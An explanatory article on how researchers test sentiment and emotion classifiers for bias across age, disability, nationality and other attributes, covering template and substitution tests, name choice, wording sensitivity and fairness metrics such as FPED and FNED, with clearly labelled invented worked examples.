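# Bias in sentiment and emotion classifiers across age, disability, nationality, sexual orientation and other attributes

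## What sentiment and emotion classifiers do and what bias in them means

A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive, neutral or negative, or scores it on that scale. An emotion classifier labels a text with an emotion such as anger, fear, sadness or joy, or scores the intensity of each. Companies use them to sort customer feedback and improve chatbots, and researchers use them to follow public opinion on social media. Many of these classifiers give a different output when only the person described in a sentence changes, for example from a young person to an old one, or from someone with a British name to someone with a Moroccan one. Most research on bias in these classifiers is about that change in output.

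To track opinion, researchers use a classifier to label every post from some period, then compare the share that expresses an emotion such as anger with the share in an ordinary period. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, cite earlier findings of a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a Spanish prime minister, a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and an 80% rise in anger after the Hanau shootings in Germany. If a classifier tends to label posts as negative when they mention a certain group, it could report a rise in negative sentiment just because people are mentioning that group more often. Bias can also affect how individuals are treated in customer service. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis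 Systems*, give the example of a support system that puts a call from an angry man ahead of a call from an equally angry woman.

### From a sentence to a label

A neural network classifier given the sentence "The young man next door called about the parcel" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token (several hundred, in common models). The network's layers then recompute each list using the others, so the numbers for "man" come to depend on the "young" before it. Finally, the network produces one raw score for each label.

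Suppose the raw scores for a sentence are 0.2 for negative, 1.5 for neutral and 0.4 for positive. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. The probabilities are 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21 respectively. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, which is neutral.

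No step in this process separates the tone of a sentence from its subject. The network receives both "young" and "terrible" as lists of numbers, and how much either word changes the result depends on what the network learned in training.

### Word lists, fine-tuned networks and prompted language models

Older tools such as VADER and TextBlob use a dictionary instead of a neural network. The dictionary gives words a positive or negative value, and the tool combines the values of the words in a text into a score from −1 to 1. The user chooses which scores count as neutral. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* treats VADER scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, while *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), a comparison of tools on posts from online health communities, uses −0.1 and 0.1. A post with a score of 0.07 would therefore count as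 positive in the first study and neutral in the second.

With a word list, anyone can look up which word moved the score, but the list doesn't account for context. *Words Matter* (2025), a study of company texts and economic risk, points out that a dictionary on its own cannot handle "not good" or sarcasm. VADER adds hand-written rules to catch some of these cases. In tests for bias, swapping "young" for "old" cannot change the score if the dictionary has no entry for either word. If it does have entries, any difference in score comes from those entries, which the user can read and edit.

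The difference is much harder to find in a fine-tuned network. Developers build these classifiers in two stages. In pretraining, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa learns general patterns of language from a very large collection of text, mostly by filling in hidden words. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on examples that people have labelled, until it performs one task. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) describes a RoBERTa classifier that many studies use for tweets. It was trained on about 124 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 and then fine-tuned for sentiment on a standard collection called TweetEval.

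Emotion classifiers are trained the same way, but with more labels. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had people label 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral", then fine-tuned BERT on the labelled comments. The model's average F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.46. It rose to 0.64 when they merged the emotions into six broad ones, and to 0.69 when they used only sentiment categories. Even without considering bias, these models have difficulty telling similar emotions apart.

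The newest approach uses a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, without fine-tuning it for the task. The user gives the model the text and an instruction. Smirnov and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to reply with only one label, either negative, neutral or positive. This is convenient, but unless the tester can also see the model's probabilities, a test for bias will miss any shift too small to change the label.

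All of these approaches are in current use. Smirnov and colleagues compared three dictionaries, five fine-tuned models and nine language models, and described the first two sets as popular or commonly used. According to *Words Matter*, dictionaries remain popular in finance and economics because they are simple. Language models are newer. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) searched leading journals from 2022 to September 2025 for papers that prompt language models to measure social concepts, and all the papers it found appeared in 2023 or later. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), versions of BERT fine-tuned on Turkish text still beat prompted language models at sorting Turkish text into three sentiment classes. Prompted models also need more computing power, as *Model in Distress* (2026) notes in a study of French social media text.

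Download figures point the same way. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) analysed downloads from the main public site for sharing models. Text encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, made up more than 45% of them, and text-generating language models 9.5%. Several of the fifty publishers, including the Cardiff group cardiffnlp and an individual named Sam Lowe, are on the list mainly because of their sentiment or emotion classifiers. The page for cardiffnlp's *Sentiment Analysis* collection lists 4.26 million downloads for its leading model. Downloads are only a rough measure of use. As Friedman observes in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, a downloaded model may never run, or may answer billions of requests. Download figures also leave out people who use a language model through a company's paid service.

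Most users take a classifier off the shelf, without retraining it. They often choose one by its download count, likes or newness, according to *Model Hubs and Beyond*, an evaluation of 500 sentiment models. The choice matters because different tools can label the same posts very differently. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, assembled 527 million Reddit posts about age, disability, sexuality, race, body weight and skin tone, and labelled them with three sentiment tools. TextBlob labelled 20.3% of the posts negative, VADER 35.1%, and Stanza, which uses a neural network, 64.0%. Correcting for each tool's general leaning towards positive or negative labels barely improved the agreement, so the tools also disagreed about which posts were more negative.

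### The vocabulary of a test

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) defines the basic terms, which come from work on fairness. A sensitive attribute is a category such as age, disability, nationality or sexual orientation. A group is one value of an attribute; for age, the paper uses young, adult and old. An identity term is a word, phrase or name that signals membership of a group. A group usually has many identity terms, such as "old", "elderly" and "aged 80" for old people.

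Changing one word in the sentence about the parcel produces a counterfactual pair, two sentences that are identical except for the identity term. The probabilities below are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Sentence | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Reported label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The young man next door called about the parcel. | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 | neutral |
| The old man next door called about the parcel. | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | negative |

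The score gap is the difference between the classifier's scores for the two sentences. If the tester uses the probability of "negative" as the score, the gap is 0.48 − 0.17 = 0.31. Here the reported label also changes from neutral to negative, which is called a label flip. If the second sentence had scored 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, the gap would have been 0.13, but the label would have stayed neutral. A tester who counts only labels would find no bias in that case, but one who averages scores would.

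One pair of sentences proves very little because it compares only two words in one setting. A claim about age bias needs many sentences and several terms for each age group.

### Three things called bias

The gap in the table concerns the people a text mentions. The sentence about the old man next door gets the worse score whatever the writer's age. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 systems entered in a competition for this kind of bias, and found that most gave slightly but consistently higher scores to sentences mentioning one gender or one race.

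A classifier can also be less accurate on text written by some groups of people. Kiritchenko and Mohammad explicitly left this question out of their study. Smirnov and colleagues found more errors on posts by men than by women. The two problems can occur separately. For example, a classifier might score "young man" and "old man" identically but still misread how older people express themselves, since their posts need not mention age.

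Another problem is the leanings of the people who labelled the training data. All 82 labellers for GoEmotions were native English speakers from India, while the comments came from Reddit, whose users tend to be young and male. Demszky and colleagues cite evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions, so the mismatch may be harmless in general. But labellers do make more errors on some groups' writing than on others'. Smirnov and colleagues looked at 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written by someone who had named the emotion involved. Five other people then guessed the emotion with the emotion word removed. They were wrong 27.8% of the time when the writer was a man and 23.6% when the writer was a woman. A model trained on such labels learns the errors too. These leanings may cause the other two problems, but finding them does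 not by itself show that a finished classifier treats anyone differently.

Most of the evidence on age, disability, nationality and sexual orientation concerns the people mentioned in a text rather than its author, largely for practical reasons. A tester can write a thousand sentences about old and young people in an afternoon, but measuring accuracy by author requires real posts, reliable information about who wrote them and some way to know what the writers felt. Smirnov and colleagues had such data, which are rare, because users of TalkLife, the platform they studied, tag their own posts with a mood and can state their gender.

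Research on toxicity classifiers, which estimate whether text is abusive, uses some of the same test sentences. Detecting abuse is a different task from classifying sentiment or emotion, and a result for one kind of classifier does not apply to the other.

### The norm of equal scores

The tests are based on the norm that changing only the group mentioned in a text should not change its score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad test the hypothesis that a system should give equal emotion intensity to two sentences that differ only in the gender or race of the person mentioned. Czarnowska and colleagues classify this norm as counterfactual fairness, as distinct from group fairness, which compares a classifier's performance across sets of texts.

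The norm of equal scores is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing the correct score for each sentence, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test sentences came without correct scores. The norm is also weak for the same reason, since a classifier that called every sentence neutral would meet it perfectly and be useless. Equal scores are therefore only meaningful if the classifier is also reasonably accurate on ordinary text.

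The norm is open to dispute. Kiritchenko and Mohammad grant that some learned associations help, such as the one between "cockroach" and unpleasant situations. A developer might extend the argument to people. If posts with the words "old man" were complaints more often than posts with "young man", a classifier that leaned negative on ambiguous sentences containing "old man" would make fewer errors overall, and training rewards fewer errors.

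The answer depends on how the output is used. The sentence about the parcel contains no complaint, and a system that acts on its label would treat one neighbour worse because of what other people have written about men his age. The problem is worse for a researcher measuring attitudes to old people, because the association the classifier has learned would appear in the results as a finding. Hemmatian and colleagues warn that where training data link a group with hostile language, a difference between groups may come from the tool and not from the posts. The case for equal scores seems strong for these uses, but it is weaker for a rough count of happy and unhappy customers in which no one compares groups or acts on a single label.

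Another objection is that swapping a word often changes more than the group a sentence mentions. "My old boss" usually means a former boss, while "my young boss" can only be about age. "The old man ran the marathon" describes a more remarkable feat than the same sentence about a young man, and a human reader might well find it more positive. Some descriptors, including several terms for disability, arguably have a negative meaning of their own. In such cases a score gap may reflect a real difference in meaning, so the result depends heavily on which sentences the tester chooses.

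## How test sentences are built

Testers either write templates, which are sentences with a slot for an identity term, or run substitution tests, in which they take sentences people have already written and change who the sentences are about.

### Filling a template

A tester might start with the template "The [person] next door called about the parcel". To compare young and old people, the tester lists several identity terms for each group, such as "young man" and "elderly woman". A short program then puts every term into every template, so five templates and twenty terms give 100 sentences.

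The last step is to check the grammar. "A" has to become "an" before "elderly", some descriptors follow the noun ("a man who uses a wheelchair"), and later pronouns have to match. Otherwise the classifier may react to a grammatical mistake rather than to the group mentioned.

The tester can fix the intended sentiment by adding another slot for an emotion word. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this in seven of their eleven templates, such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion word]". With "angry" in the slot, the sentence is negative whoever it describes. Every group also appears in the same settings, so any score gap within a pair must come from the identity term.

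The drawback of templates is that they produce sentences people rarely write, while real posts are usually messier. Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023), in *CALM*, compared the templates of several bias tests and found that many sets had 30 or fewer templates, often averaging under ten words. A large number of finished sentences can hide how few templates a test uses. A tester who puts 1,000 terms into five templates has 5,000 sentences but only five settings, and an oddity in one template affects a fifth of the results.

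### HolisticBias

For the HolisticBias dataset, described in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), Smith, Hall and colleagues collected 594 descriptors. These cover 13 sensitive attributes, called axes in the paper, including age, ability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. The researchers combined the descriptors with 30 nouns, such as "grandmother" and "veteran", and 26 templates. This would give 463,320 sentences, but seven descriptors, such as "Latina", are used only with nouns of one gender, which leaves 459,758. A later version, described in *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), has over 472,000.

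The team began with its own list of terms, then added words that a language model places close to them, as well as synonyms and antonyms from a dictionary database. Over two dozen people then commented on the list and added terms. They included specialists in preferred language about disability and members of Black, Latino, Asian American and LGBTQ+ communities. The team marked some terms as dispreferred, such as "wheelchair-bound", or polarising, such as "Latinx". It kept outdated words such as "handicapped" because people still use them, but left out slurs, which a simple blocklist can catch.

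The list is still US-centric because its nationalities come from countries where many US immigrants were born. It includes "Salvadoran" but not "British" or "Moroccan".

Smith and colleagues ran the sentences through a classifier that flags offensive remarks in conversations. It detects toxicity rather than sentiment, but its scores show how much the sentence around a descriptor matters. For each of six templates, the table gives the average probability of "offensive" and how widely that probability varies between descriptors (the standard deviation).

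| Template | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| I'm [a person]. | 2.5% | 8.6 |
| I have a friend who is [a person]. | 5.0% | 14.3 |
| How do you feel about [people]? | 15.0% | 18.7 |
| I'm not [a person]. | 28.8% | 25.0 |
| I love [people]. | 45.2% | 30.8 |
| I hate [people]. | 99.5% | 1.1 |

A tester who used only the "I hate" template would have found almost no difference between groups, because nearly every sentence scored close to 100%. But with the "I love" template, sentences about people "with a PhD" scored below 2.5%, those about people "with a limb difference" about 75%, and those about people "with dementia" at least 99%. The classifier was clearly wrong, since loving people with dementia is not offensive.

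The cause of the error is less clear. The dataset includes a few words that the team treated as meaningless, to show how a model handles an unfamiliar descriptor. One of them, "fitch", also scored about 75% in the "I love" template. Some of the high scores may therefore come from unfamiliar wording rather than from anything the classifier learned about the group.

### Changing real sentences

Substitution tests avoid artificial sentences by starting from real ones. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) automated the method for sentiment classifiers, using film reviews and tweets. To test for gender bias, the program finds a person's name in a text and the other words that refer to that person. It replaces them all, so that "Jake", "his" and "he" become "Julia", "her" and "she". Everything else stays the same, including spelling mistakes and sarcasm. The program then checks whether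 the classifier's label changes between the versions.

The software that links names to pronouns makes mistakes, so the program keeps a text only if it finds exactly one person with a consistent set of references. This leaves out many texts about several people. The tester also has less control over sentiment than with a template. A film review may come with a positive or negative label, but most comments have no label, so someone would have to judge what the writer meant.

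Replacing words can also produce unlikely sentences. Asyrofi and colleagues had two native English speakers rate from 1 to 3 how natural the altered texts were. The average was 3.0 for names from different countries, 2.61 for gender and 1.77 for occupations. In one review, the "driver of the tour car" became the "secretary of the tour car". The occupation average is below 2, the middle of the scale, so those sentences were rather poor, and a classifier may have reacted to their oddness. The researchers considered 1.77 passable because they took 1.5 as the middle.

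Even a perfect rating only means that the text reads smoothly. One altered review uses a Somali name in a passage about a jazz musician in Germany, and says that several universities have studied the musician's way of seeing things. The grammar is fine, but the claim was presumably true only of the person in the original.

Neither substitution nor templates are reliably better at exposing bias. In models trained on tweets, Asyrofi and colleagues found 124,417 pairs whose label flipped when the gender changed, against 2,110 with Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates, but they used many more test sentences. Added up over five models, substitution gave about 2.0 flips per test sentence and templates gave 0.25. For models trained on film reviews, templates gave more flips per sentence, 2.7 against 0.28.

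### Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis

An earlier substitution test, described in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), used the names of famous people. The researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". The researchers replaced one pronoun per comment with the names of controversial people, chosen by how often Wikipedia users edited their pages. They started from pronouns because comments that already contained names would have carried those names' cultural associations.

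A sentiment classifier then scored every version from −1 to 1, and a toxicity classifier scored each from 0 to 1. For the same comment, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names differed on average by 0.36 to 0.42 in sentiment, depending on the source, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in toxicity. Because the sentiment scale is twice as long, these gaps cover 18–21% of the sentiment scale and 10–12% of the toxicity scale. The sentiment classifier was still more sensitive to the choice of name, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

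Prabhakaran and colleagues also counted changed labels, though only for toxicity. They calculated what share of the comments labelled toxic in at least one version, with the pronoun or with the name, were labelled toxic in only one. The average over all names was between 10% and 40%, depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic. This is not a share of all comments, most of which may never have come near that score. Names generally shifted the score more in comments that started with a low toxicity score, so a test made up of extreme sentences could miss much of the effect.

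Swapping names can also change a sentence's meaning. The researchers give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should not get the same score. They argue that a trend over thousands of comments still points to a systematic bias. That seems right for "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Rihanna", which the sentiment classifier scored −0.10 and −0.60. But the researchers picked controversial people because a bias was more likely to show, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about ordinary names or about groups.

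### Descriptors or names

Testers have to choose between identifying a group with an explicit descriptor and using a name that suggests it. A descriptor makes the group clear, but it stands out, since few people write "my heterosexual neighbour". A name fits naturally into almost any sentence but works only for some attributes. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) points out that first names can suggest gender or race but hardly disability or sexual orientation.

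A name can also suggest several attributes at once. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note that South Indian names often indicate caste, and that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. A tester who used Kevin to represent Germans in general would also be measuring bias about class. Associations vary by country too. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

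Gautam and colleagues cite an evaluation in which tools that guess gender or race from names were wrong for between 4.6% and 86% of people, depending on the tool. Such errors are a serious problem when identifying real people, but they matter less in a bias test, which uses sentences about invented people to measure what the classifier has learned to associate with a name.

A name's rarity is harder to control for. White men's names appear most often in pretraining text, and common names are more likely to be kept as a single token. An and Rudinger separated the effect of demographic group from that of token count by comparing 686 names in a task about social situations. BERT usually behaved differently for names from different groups with the same number of tokens, and for names from the same group with different numbers of tokens. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.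 A difference in results between "Nancy" and "Nichelle" could therefore come from race, rarity or both.

Testers can choose names with equal numbers of tokens, but they have to do this separately for each model because BERT keeps "Nancy" whole, while RoBERTa splits it into "N" and "ancy". They should probably match names by popularity too. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six language models choose between pairs of names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, popularity influenced the choice more than race did, but less than gender or age.

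*Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) compared names with explicit descriptors of race and gender and found the same general trends but different values. A tester who uses both can therefore be more confident in the direction of a bias that appears with each, but shouldn't assume that a gap between names is the same size as the gap between descriptors.

### The same template in other words

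The main criticism of templates is that small changes in wording can change the result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 40 new versions of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's seven templates with emotion words. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion word]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion word] due to the situation". Some versions differed only in an exclamation mark. The researchers kept the versions that a majority of a small group of language-processing experts approved.

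The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa for sentiment and checked, for each template, whether it scored sentences about men or about women significantly higher. For 13 of the 40 new versions, the result differed from the original template's. Nine versions lost a significant difference in favour of men, three gained one, and one changed from favouring men to favouring women.

A third is a large share of verdicts to change, but a verdict can change when a gap shrinks only slightly and is no longer statistically significant. The direction of the bias was more stable. The model favoured men in 28 of the 40 versions and women in one, and the other 11 showed no significant difference. Together, these results support the conclusion that the model favoured men, but someone who picked one version at random would have had a 30% chance of missing it. The experiment covered only one sentiment model and only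 gender.

Changing the template's wording had a larger effect in other tasks. Seshadri and colleagues also tested which traits RoBERTa associated with men when it filled in a missing word. With "[person] is [trait]", it linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. The figure was 67% with "was" instead of "is" and 6% with "can be described as", so a tester can learn almost nothing about this association from a single template.

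In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) independently found similar problems in tests of bias about occupations. One test checks whether a model infers someone's gender from their job. Changing phrases such as "the doctor bought" to "the doctor did not buy" should not affect that inference, but it lowered one model's score from 41.6 to 13.4 and changed its rank relative to another model.

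Newer language models are also sensitive to wording, though some of the variation is noise. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 statements containing stereotypes. Across five equivalent versions of the question, the answer changed at least once in 17.1% of cases. In a fairer comparison, with three runs each, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and in 6.3% when it stayed the same, so more than half of the instability would have occurred without any rewording.

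### Using more wordings

The simplest remedy is to write several paraphrases of each template and report how much the results vary. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using larger and more diverse sets of templates and involving people more in writing them. Selvam and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of uncertainty with each bias score, so that readers can tell whether a difference between two models is larger than the variation caused by the choice of sentences.

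A test can use more varied templates without becoming larger. Gan and colleagues compared ways of choosing 200 responses per model. When all 200 came from one template, the bias score differed by an average of 10.6 percentage points from the score for the full set of templates. Drawing 200 at random from the full set reduced this error to 1.9 points. Their templates also varied the task and the role given to the model, so paraphrasing alone would probably help less.

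Another remedy is to make templates from real text. Gupta and colleagues took examples from sixteen existing datasets and replaced people's names and pronouns with slots. The resulting 224 templates, 77 of them for sentiment, average 38.5 words. When they reworded the templates, the overall bias scores of five language models changed by less than 10%. The scores were stable because they average over all the rewordings, and individual templates still gave very different results. The dataset covers only gender and race.

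Paraphrases can also reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to a published test, since such a model would look fair only in the original wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports this check on two commercial models that rated places on subjective qualities such as intelligence, one of them GPT-6 Luna. Neither model was less biased with the original wording. But when the researchers reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61% for places given as map coordinates. Testers who reword prompts therefore need to report refusals too, because a model may answer about different places or people under each wording.

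## How a difference between groups is scored

After a classifier scores every test sentence, the tester has to turn hundreds or thousands of scores into a measure of bias. Researchers use many formulas, or metrics, for this, and two metrics can give very different impressions of the same scores. Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on social bias in language software and found 26 metrics that compare a system's performance on a practical task across groups. They expressed 22 of these as versions of three general metrics.

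In this invented example, a tester fills each of two templates with a positive meaning with one identity term per age group. The classifier chooses between "positive" and "negative", and the table gives the probability it assigns to "positive".

| | Young | Adult | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Template 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.755 | 0.605 |

### Group fairness and counterfactual fairness

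Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across groups. The tester pools all the sentences about each group, calculates a statistic such as accuracy for each pool, and compares the results. The sentences don't need to match across groups, so the tester can use ordinary posts, some about young people and others about old people. Counterfactual fairness requires the output to stay the same when only the group mentioned in a sentence changes. The tester compares the outputs for different versions of each sentence, then averages the results over all the sentences.

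With the scores above, both approaches give the same gap between young and old. The group averages differ by 0.19, and the gaps within the two templates, 0.31 and 0.07, also average 0.19. But suppose the classifier had favoured old people in template 2, with 0.90 for young and 0.97 for old. The group averages would then be 0.76 and 0.64, a difference of 0.12, because the gap in template 2 would partly cancel the gap in template 1. The average gap within templates would still be 0.19. A tester who relies on group averages can therefore miss a classifier that treats old people worse in some settings and better in others.

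### The three general metrics

Each metric in the framework consists of two functions. The scoring function, φ, turns the classifier's output for a set of sentences into a score, such as the average probability of "positive" or the share of errors. The comparison function, d, combines the scores for different groups into one number, such as the absolute difference between them.

A tester who wants to know how much the groups differ from one another can use the pairwise comparison metric. If S(a) is the set of test sentences about group a, the group version is:

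(1/N) × Σ d(φ(S(a)), φ(S(b))), summed over every pair of groups a and b

N is normally the number of pairs, so the result is the average difference between two groups. For the counterfactual version, the tester does the same calculation for each template and averages over all M templates:

(1/(M × N)) × Σⱼ Σ d(φ(Sⱼ(a)), φ(Sⱼ(b))), summed over every template j and every pair of groups

In the example, the three gaps in template 1 are 0.07, 0.24 and 0.31, which average about 0.207. Those in template 2 are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.07, which average about 0.047. The metric is the mean of these two averages, about 0.127.

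The background comparison metric compares each group with a reference, β:

(1/N) × Σ d(φ(β), φ(S(a))), summed over every group a

The reference, or background, against which each group is compared can be all the test sentences, the sentences about a privileged group, or the original sentence before any swap. This metric suits a tester who wants to know whether particular groups fare differently from some norm. With adults as the background, the average absolute gap is 0.04 for young people and 0.15 for old people. A tester can average these two gaps to get 0.095 or report each group's gap separately.

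For a quick check of whether an attribute has any effect at all, the multi-group comparison metric takes all the groups at once:

d(φ(S(a)), φ(S(b)), φ(S(c)), …)

Its counterfactual version is again an average over templates.

The name-swapping test of Prabhakaran and colleagues has one background metric and two multi-group metrics. Perturbation score sensitivity, the background metric, is the average change in score when a given name replaces the original word. Perturbation score range is the highest score minus the lowest for each sentence, averaged over sentences. In the age example, the ranges for the two templates are 0.31 and 0.07, which average 0.19. Perturbation score deviation uses the standard deviation instead of the range. The deviations for the same templates are about 0.13 and 0.03, which average 0.08. Neither the range nor the deviation shows which group received the low scores.

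With three groups, the average pairwise gap is always two-thirds of the range, because the gaps on either side of the middle group add up to the range. The two metrics therefore give the same information. With more groups or names, the ratio can vary. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' sentiment results, the average deviation was 0.07 to 0.08 and the average range was about five times as large, so most names shifted the score much less than the range alone would suggest.

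The scoring function can also return a list of probabilities instead of an average, which matters when a group has several identity terms. Suppose that in one template "old" scores 0.2 and "elderly" 0.8, while both terms for young people score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between their scores is 0.3. This distance, which two of the 22 metrics use, is the average distance the scores would have to move for one list to match the other.

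### Probabilities or labels

Of the 16 group metrics in the framework, 13 use the labels a classifier reports. All six counterfactual metrics use probabilities.

If the classifier labels a sentence "positive" whenever the probability is at least 0.5, it gets only one sentence wrong, the one about an old person in template 1. Accuracy is 100% on sentences about young people and adults and 50% on sentences about old people. The gap of 0.31 in template 1 counts as a full error, while the gap of 0.07 in template 2 does not change any labels.

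The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.3 the classifier would label all six sentences positive, and a tester would find no bias. At 0.6 it would also label the adult version of template 1 negative. The classifier would then seem to treat adults and old people equally badly, even though the adult score is much closer to the young score than to the old one.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, object to metrics based on one threshold mainly because of this dependence. They worked on toxicity classifiers, whose users often choose their own thresholds or use the scores to sort comments, but the argument applies to sentiment too. Suppose a classifier gives a negative sentence about a young person a positive probability of 0.40, and the positive sentence about an old person 0.31. No threshold could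 label both correctly. Borkan and colleagues instead calculate how often a classifier puts a positive and a negative example in the wrong order, both within a group and between that group and everyone else.

Labels still matter because many users see nothing else. *LangFair*, a 2025 paper on a software package, notes that the traditional metrics for classifiers also apply to a language model used as a classifier, if the tester knows which group each text concerns. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one metric of each type. Probabilities reveal small shifts, and labels show whether those shifts change what the user sees.

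### Signed gaps, absolute gaps and ratios

With adults as the background, the signed gaps in the example are +0.04 for young people and −0.15 for old people. Unlike the absolute gaps of 0.04 and 0.15, the signed gaps show which group gets lower scores.

Signed gaps can cancel out. If the background is the average of all three groups, the gaps are about +0.077, +0.037 and −0.113. Gaps measured this way add up to zero for any classifier, so averaging them would always show no bias. It is safer to use absolute gaps for the overall size of the bias and signed gaps for each group.

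It isn't always obvious whether a paper uses signed or absolute differences. Prabhakaran and colleagues defined perturbation score sensitivity as a signed average, but Czarnowska and colleagues list it as using an absolute difference. In the original toxicity results for Reddit, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Absolute differences would have been positive for both sets of names.

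Of the 15 metrics in the framework that work for more than two groups, only Borkan and colleagues' two average equality gaps can be positive or negative. To calculate the version for positive sentences for old people, the tester pairs each positive sentence about an old person with each positive sentence about anyone else. The gap is one half minus the share of pairs in which the other person's sentence scores higher. In the example, this happens in six of the eight pairs, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

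This calculation uses only the order of the scores. If the scores for old people rose to 0.54 and 0.95, they would be only 0.01 below those for adults, but the average equality gap would still be −0.25. A reader could easily mistake that number for a large difference in probability.

Ratios can also mislead. In template 1, the probability of "negative" is 0.38 for young and 0.69 for old, a ratio of 1.8. In template 2, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.10, a ratio of 3.3. Template 2 looks worse by ratio, although its gap is less than a quarter as large. If the tester instead divides the probabilities of "positive" in template 2, the ratio is 0.93, which looks harmless. The absolute difference in template 2 is 0.07 whichever label is used. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reports of health risks, and argue that ratios are hard to interpret without the original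 scores.

### All sentences or those with one true label

Demographic parity is a form of group fairness that requires a classifier to label the same share of sentences positive for every group, whatever their actual sentiment. Equality of opportunity requires equal shares only among sentences that are positive.

Suppose a classifier's average probability of "positive" for sentences about young people is 0.9 when the sentences are positive and 0.1 when they are negative. For sentences about old people, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3. With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the overall average is 0.5 for both groups. A tester who pooled all the sentences would find no difference, even though the classifier is worse at recognising sentiment in sentences about old people. Separating the sentences by their true label shows a gap of 0.2 in each set.

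Pooling can also dilute a gap. If the tester in the main example added two negative templates on which every group scored 0.05, the average range would halve from 0.19 to 0.095, even though the classifier would handle positive sentences about old people just as before. For this reason, Czarnowska and colleagues added versions of several metrics that use only the sentences with a given true label. These are easy to calculate for templates but require labelled data for real posts.

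On real posts, the two forms of fairness can conflict. If posts about old people are negative more often, even a classifier that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. A template test avoids this conflict because every group has the same mix of positive and negative sentences.

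### Averages and sums

An average over many groups can hide one that the classifier treats badly. Suppose a test covers ten groups, nine with identical scores and one with a score 0.31 lower. Only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the low-scoring group, so the average pairwise gap is 0.062. The range would still be 0.31, but only separate results for each group would show which group scored lower. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend publishing these results whenever possible.

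Sums have the opposite problem, since they grow with the number of groups. The best-known examples are the false positive equality difference (FPED) and false negative equality difference (FNED), which Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive sentences that a classifier labels negative, and FNED is:

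Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|, summed over every identity term t

FPED uses the false positive rate, the share of truly negative sentences that a classifier labels positive. FPED cannot be calculated for the age example because it has no negative sentences.

At a threshold of 0.5, the false negative rate in the example is 0 for young people, 0 for adults, 0.5 for old people and 0.167 overall. FNED is therefore 0.167 + 0.167 + 0.333 = 0.667. If the tester adds "teenage", "middle-aged" and "elderly", and the classifier scores them exactly like "young", "adult" and "old", the overall rate stays the same but FNED doubles to 1.33. Dividing FNED by the number of terms gives 0.22 in both cases.

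Not dividing by the number of groups did no harm in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, which compared several toxicity classifiers using the same terms. It matters when someone compares a score for three age groups with a score for thirteen disability groups, or compares scores from different papers. According to Czarnowska and colleagues, many later studies relied only on FPED and FNED.
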